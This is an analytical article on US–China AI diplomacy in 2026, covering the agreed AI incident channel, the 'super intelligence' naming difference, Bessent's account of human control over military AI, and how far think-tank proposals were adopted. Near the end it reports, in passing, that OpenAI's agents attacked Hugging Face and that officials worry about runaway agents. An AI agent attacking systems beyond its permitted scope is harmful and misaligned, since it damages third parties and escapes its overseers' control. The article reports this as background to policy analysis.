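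Under Trump, the two governments resumed official talks as part of their trade negotiations. China's commerce ministry said the first AI dialogue under this arrangement took place during the eighth round of trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng chaired it.

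Both men have direct access to their presidents, which should help them settle questions that diplomats would have to refer to their superiors. But they also bargain over tariffs and rare earths. The trade truce lasts only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, and the AI talks could stop if the truce collapsed. A trade forum also gives Beijing an obvious place to ask for relief from chip controls. Scott Singer of Carnegie blamed the failure in Geneva partly on Chinese officials who had come to make that request.

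### One agreement, two names

In September, the two leaders agreed to "establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" and to set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, according to the Chinese text quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The White House fact sheet describes both commitments in almost the same terms, but replaces "AI" with "SI", for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term.

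*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the fact sheet also says both leaders agreed to use the new term. Chinese state media have not adopted it. Xinhua's bulletin *Urgent* (2026) mentions only AI. It also says the next round will take place "in November", while the White House says "by November".

The name could cause trouble if the governments disagreed about what the channel covers. Arab48, an Arabic-language news site, reports that the new term applies to the emerging technologies covered by the dialogue. An official who wanted to avoid sending a warning could argue that an ordinary hacking agent is not "super intelligent". That seems unlikely while Trump uses the word for AI in general, but defining "incident" would remove the doubt.

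Neither text contains such a definition. The governments have agreed that the channel should exist, but according to Arab48, the White House document doesn't specify which agencies will run it, how it will work or which incidents should trigger its use. The Greek technology site InfoCom reports that the channel has no start date.

The two leaders also explained the agreement very differently. At the White House on 24 September, Xi said the two countries should continue their dialogue, prevent the misuse of AI together and keep it under human control, according to Xinhua. Two days later, Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* also quotes him as "not looking to open it up", because he believed America was at least a year ahead. His position is compatible with warnings about accidents, but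 much less so with sharing safety research.

China's foreign ministry said that the two sides had also agreed at the summit to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. CBS News describes the one-page Chinese statement as light on details. If the memorandum gives commanders a hotline that they answer, it could help after an uncrewed vessel opens fire, even if the text never mentions AI.

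### What did Trump and Xi agree in Shenzhen?

Bessent set modest aims for the dialogue before the November summit. In his New York speech, he said it should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to share good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command.

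Bessent announced a larger agreement on 20 November, the day after Trump and Xi met. He told CNBC the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". Later in the interview he said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* gives both quotations.

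Under the first rule, an uncrewed vessel near a disputed reef would need a person's approval to open fire. Under the second, a commander could approve the patrol and let the vessel fire on its own, since a single patrol is hardly a major operation. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report, raises a similar question that the American administration has not answered: would it be enough for a commander to approve a whole operation, or would somebody have to confirm each strike?

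China has not confirmed either version. Xinhua's Chinese-language account of the Shenzhen meeting says that Xi called for better coordination to guard against AI safety risks and to ensure that AI always stays under human control. The account doesn't mention armed forces. "Super intelligence" appears only in its summary of Trump's remarks, as one of three areas for closer cooperation, along with farm products and energy. In September, Xinhua had used the ordinary Chinese word for AI even when summarising Trump.

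VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks included Bessent's understanding. He may still have described the conversation accurately, because leaders often say more in private than their officials publish, and Xi's general sentence about human control is compatible with a rule on military AI. But Washington would find it hard to accuse Beijing of breaking a promise that Beijing has never acknowledged. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* says neither government has explained how the understanding would work in practice or how anyone would monitor it.

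Trump's accounts were vaguer. He told NBC that he and Xi both thought at least some minimal limits on the technology would be good. When asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not discussed definitions, according to the Hong Kong news site HK01. He told Fox News that the two countries would work together on sensible rules, United Daily News reports. But at the regional summit in Shenzhen that week, he said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation". A bilateral arrangement with Beijing would be consistent with that position, but he has not said what it would contain.

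### Did the November round take place?

United Daily News reported that the two governments had confirmed 27 November for the next AI dialogue. No public account of the meeting seems to have followed, so officials may have met quietly or postponed it. Washington could also count the Shenzhen summit as the promised exchange, since Bessent had said the summit would advance the dialogue.

The statements that did follow were mostly about the technology dispute. On 16 November the US Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. China's commerce ministry objected on 1 December to the restrictions and to US sanctions on Chinese AI start-ups accused of stealing trade secrets, according to Global Times' *China firmly opposes US ‘business risk advisory’*. Three days later the foreign ministry warned against a "technological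 iron curtain".

News' *China warns against tech iron curtain of export controls* (2026) also reports that Beijing has proposed export controls on Chinese AI tools trained with sensitive data and capable of hacking. The proposal may be retaliation, but it could also keep some dangerous tools away from foreign criminals, which would make it a safeguard that one country adopts without waiting for the other. Sky News Arabia reported that Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December.

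### How much of the research agenda have they adopted?

The table compares the main proposals with what the governments had announced by the end of November 2026.

| Proposal | Proposed or examined by | Status | What the governments have announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | Ruhl; Elmgren and Koh; Center for American Progress | Agreed in principle | Both September texts provide for one, with no start date |
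| Regular official talks | Godek and Elmgren; Institute for Security and Technology | Partly agreed | One session in September and a promise of another, but no permanent schedule |
| Thresholds for warning the other side | Elmgren and Koh; Gomez and colleagues | Not agreed | No published definition of an incident |
| Host agencies for the channel | Elmgren and Koh | Unknown | Bessent and He lead the talks; neither government has named an operator |
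| Comparison of testing methods | Singer | Unknown | Bessent expected it; no account shows that it happened |
| Shared tests | Bucknall and colleagues, among the harder options | Not agreed | No announcement |
| Human control of nuclear use | Horowitz and Scharre | Agreed in 2024 | Both governments put it in writing |
| Human control of other military AI | Kahl | Partly agreed | Bessent describes an understanding; China has not confirmed it |
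| Rules for encounters between uncrewed vessels | Horowitz and Scharre | Not agreed | Only a planned memorandum on military crisis communications |
| Pacing | Center for American Progress; Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum | Not agreed | Trump has ruled out "brakes" |
| Verification of limits | Bucknall and colleagues; Institute for Progress | Not agreed | No announcement |

The Center for American Progress had proposed five outcomes for the September talks, and the governments fully accepted only the idea of a "red phone". They promised more talks, but not a working group on pacing. They did not define a "genuine security threat" or commit to publishing safety research, and their presidents issued no joint statement about loss of control.

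A more detailed Chinese agenda appeared after the September talks in Yuyuan Tantian's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post from an account linked to China's state broadcaster. It cites a person involved in the negotiations on the Chinese side, who said that time had been very short and that the two countries planned to take up specific questions in November. The post lists three subjects:

- Define and grade AI risks, so that both sides mean the same thing by a "major risk" or a serious loss of control.
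- Decide which incidents a government must report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens if it doesn't.
- Discuss AI governance in a wider framework that gives China a full part and lets more countries be heard.

The first two subjects match the gaps in the September texts, so negotiators appear to know what is missing. But the second conflicts with Elmgren and Koh's design for a voluntary channel. Penalties for failing to warn might appeal to Beijing, because the United States would probably have to give most of the warnings. They could also make a government less willing to agree to a broad definition of an incident. The third subject goes beyond the bilateral channel that Elmgren and Koh recommend. This information comes from one post rather than an official negotiating text.

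American experts had simpler suggestions for the November talks. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger for a warning would be an AI agent getting into websites or other internet resources in either country without permission. That trigger would cover the 2026 break-ins and would not require officials to count casualties first. Melanie Sisson of Brookings thought both leaders should learn quickly of an incident involving nuclear command or similarly important infrastructure. Sam Bresnick of CSET thought the most realistic goal was a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it could do at home to reduce them.

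Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, is less hopeful about going further. He said after the Washington summit that its limited results might already be close to the most the relationship could accommodate. In his view, the United States is ahead in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any cooperation. He still thought talks could help each government understand the risks and serve as a confidence-building measure.

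The Shenzhen meeting mostly supports McGuire's judgement. The presidents added an unwritten understanding, and neither government announced progress on definitions, operators or procedures. However, two months is a short test, and some useful steps may be possible within the limit he describes. The legal scholar Gilad Abiri argued in a November article for the Chinese magazine Caixin that the next topic should be what developers must do before they release a system. A common legal duty would be a big step, but each country could compare its existing rules with the other's and improve its own without a treaty.

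### Unofficial talks that outlasted the official ones

Brookings and Tsinghua University's CISS have run their Track II dialogue on AI and security since October 2019. It has continued through two changes of American administration, unlike the official dialogue that began in Geneva, which did not last through one. Because the Track II dialogue is unofficial, participants can discuss how their own country's weapons might fail, but they can't promise that anybody will act on their conclusions.

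*Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, published in June 2026, consists of Sisson's main paper and responses by other participants. Bessent's phrase "major military operation" leaves out the small peacetime encounters that worry Colin Kahl, one of the respondents, and doesn't rule out the merely formal approval that worries another, Sun Chenghao.

Brookings continued to offer advice after the governments reached their agreement. In October, its experts discussed practical steps for the official dialogue, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). Such events present ideas to officials but do not show which ones officials used.

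### Did the research influence the governments?

Several agreements resemble earlier proposals. Christian Ruhl recommended an AI hotline in 2024, two years before the governments agreed to one. The Center for American Progress put a hotline first on its list the same month Trump and Xi accepted the idea. The Brookings–CISS publication discussed human control of weapons five months before Bessent announced an understanding about it. But officials could have arrived at both ideas without reading this work, since governments have set up hotlines with their rivals since 1963 and human control has been a standard demand in debates about military AI for years.

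Some of the researchers have documented links to the two governments. Kahl, who has taken part in the Track II talks on the American side, was the Pentagon's policy chief from 2021 to 2023 and knows how such decisions are made. But he left office before any of the agreements and served a president of the other party. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, helps lead CnAISDA and founded CISS. But the speech by Xi that Singer and colleagues took as a sign of CnAISDA's influence did not concern a channel to Washington.

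A more recent lead comes from Yuyuan Tantian, a state-linked outlet, which spoke to both a central participant in US–China Track II talks and the person involved in the Chinese negotiations for its post on the November agenda. The outlet doesn't name the participant, identify the dialogue or say that its two sources ever spoke to each other. Elmgren and Steve Kelly's trip to China in spring 2026 is also evidence of contact, but no official seems to have credited either man with the idea for the channel.

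The accidents and new models of 2026 may explain the change better than Ruhl's proposal, which had been available since 2024 without either government acting on it. In September, Bessent gave runaway agents as an example of the risks that the new arrangements should address, according to the Chinese-language newspaper Sing Tao Daily. Arab48 reports that he also mentioned cyber attacks by non-state groups. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face two months earlier.

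The Hugging Face attack can't have started the talks, because Trump and Xi agreed to open a dialogue in May and the attack began in July. The accident may have helped turn a general plan to talk into a specific plan for a channel. Anthropic's Mythos model is more likely to have prompted the talks, because the company revealed in April how good the model was at finding flaws in software. This argument also relies on timing, but Bessent's stated concern about runaway agents supports it too.

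Summit politics probably contributed too. Trump and Xi met three times between May and November and needed results to announce, and a hotline is far easier to agree to than a concession on chips or Taiwan. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests in The Straits Times that Trump's confidence in America's lead made him freer to approve talks. In that case, the same officials might lose interest if China caught up, however good the research was.

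Research could still have affected what the governments chose once they wanted an agreement. Ministers with a few days to prepare for a summit are likely to use existing ideas, and think tanks had made an AI hotline familiar, but there is no public record of this. The details of the channel would be better evidence of influence, because several proposals contain features that officials would be less likely to invent independently, such as Elmgren and Koh's idea of a deputy from CAISI and Ruhl's text line for confirming receipt. The September texts are too short to contain either.
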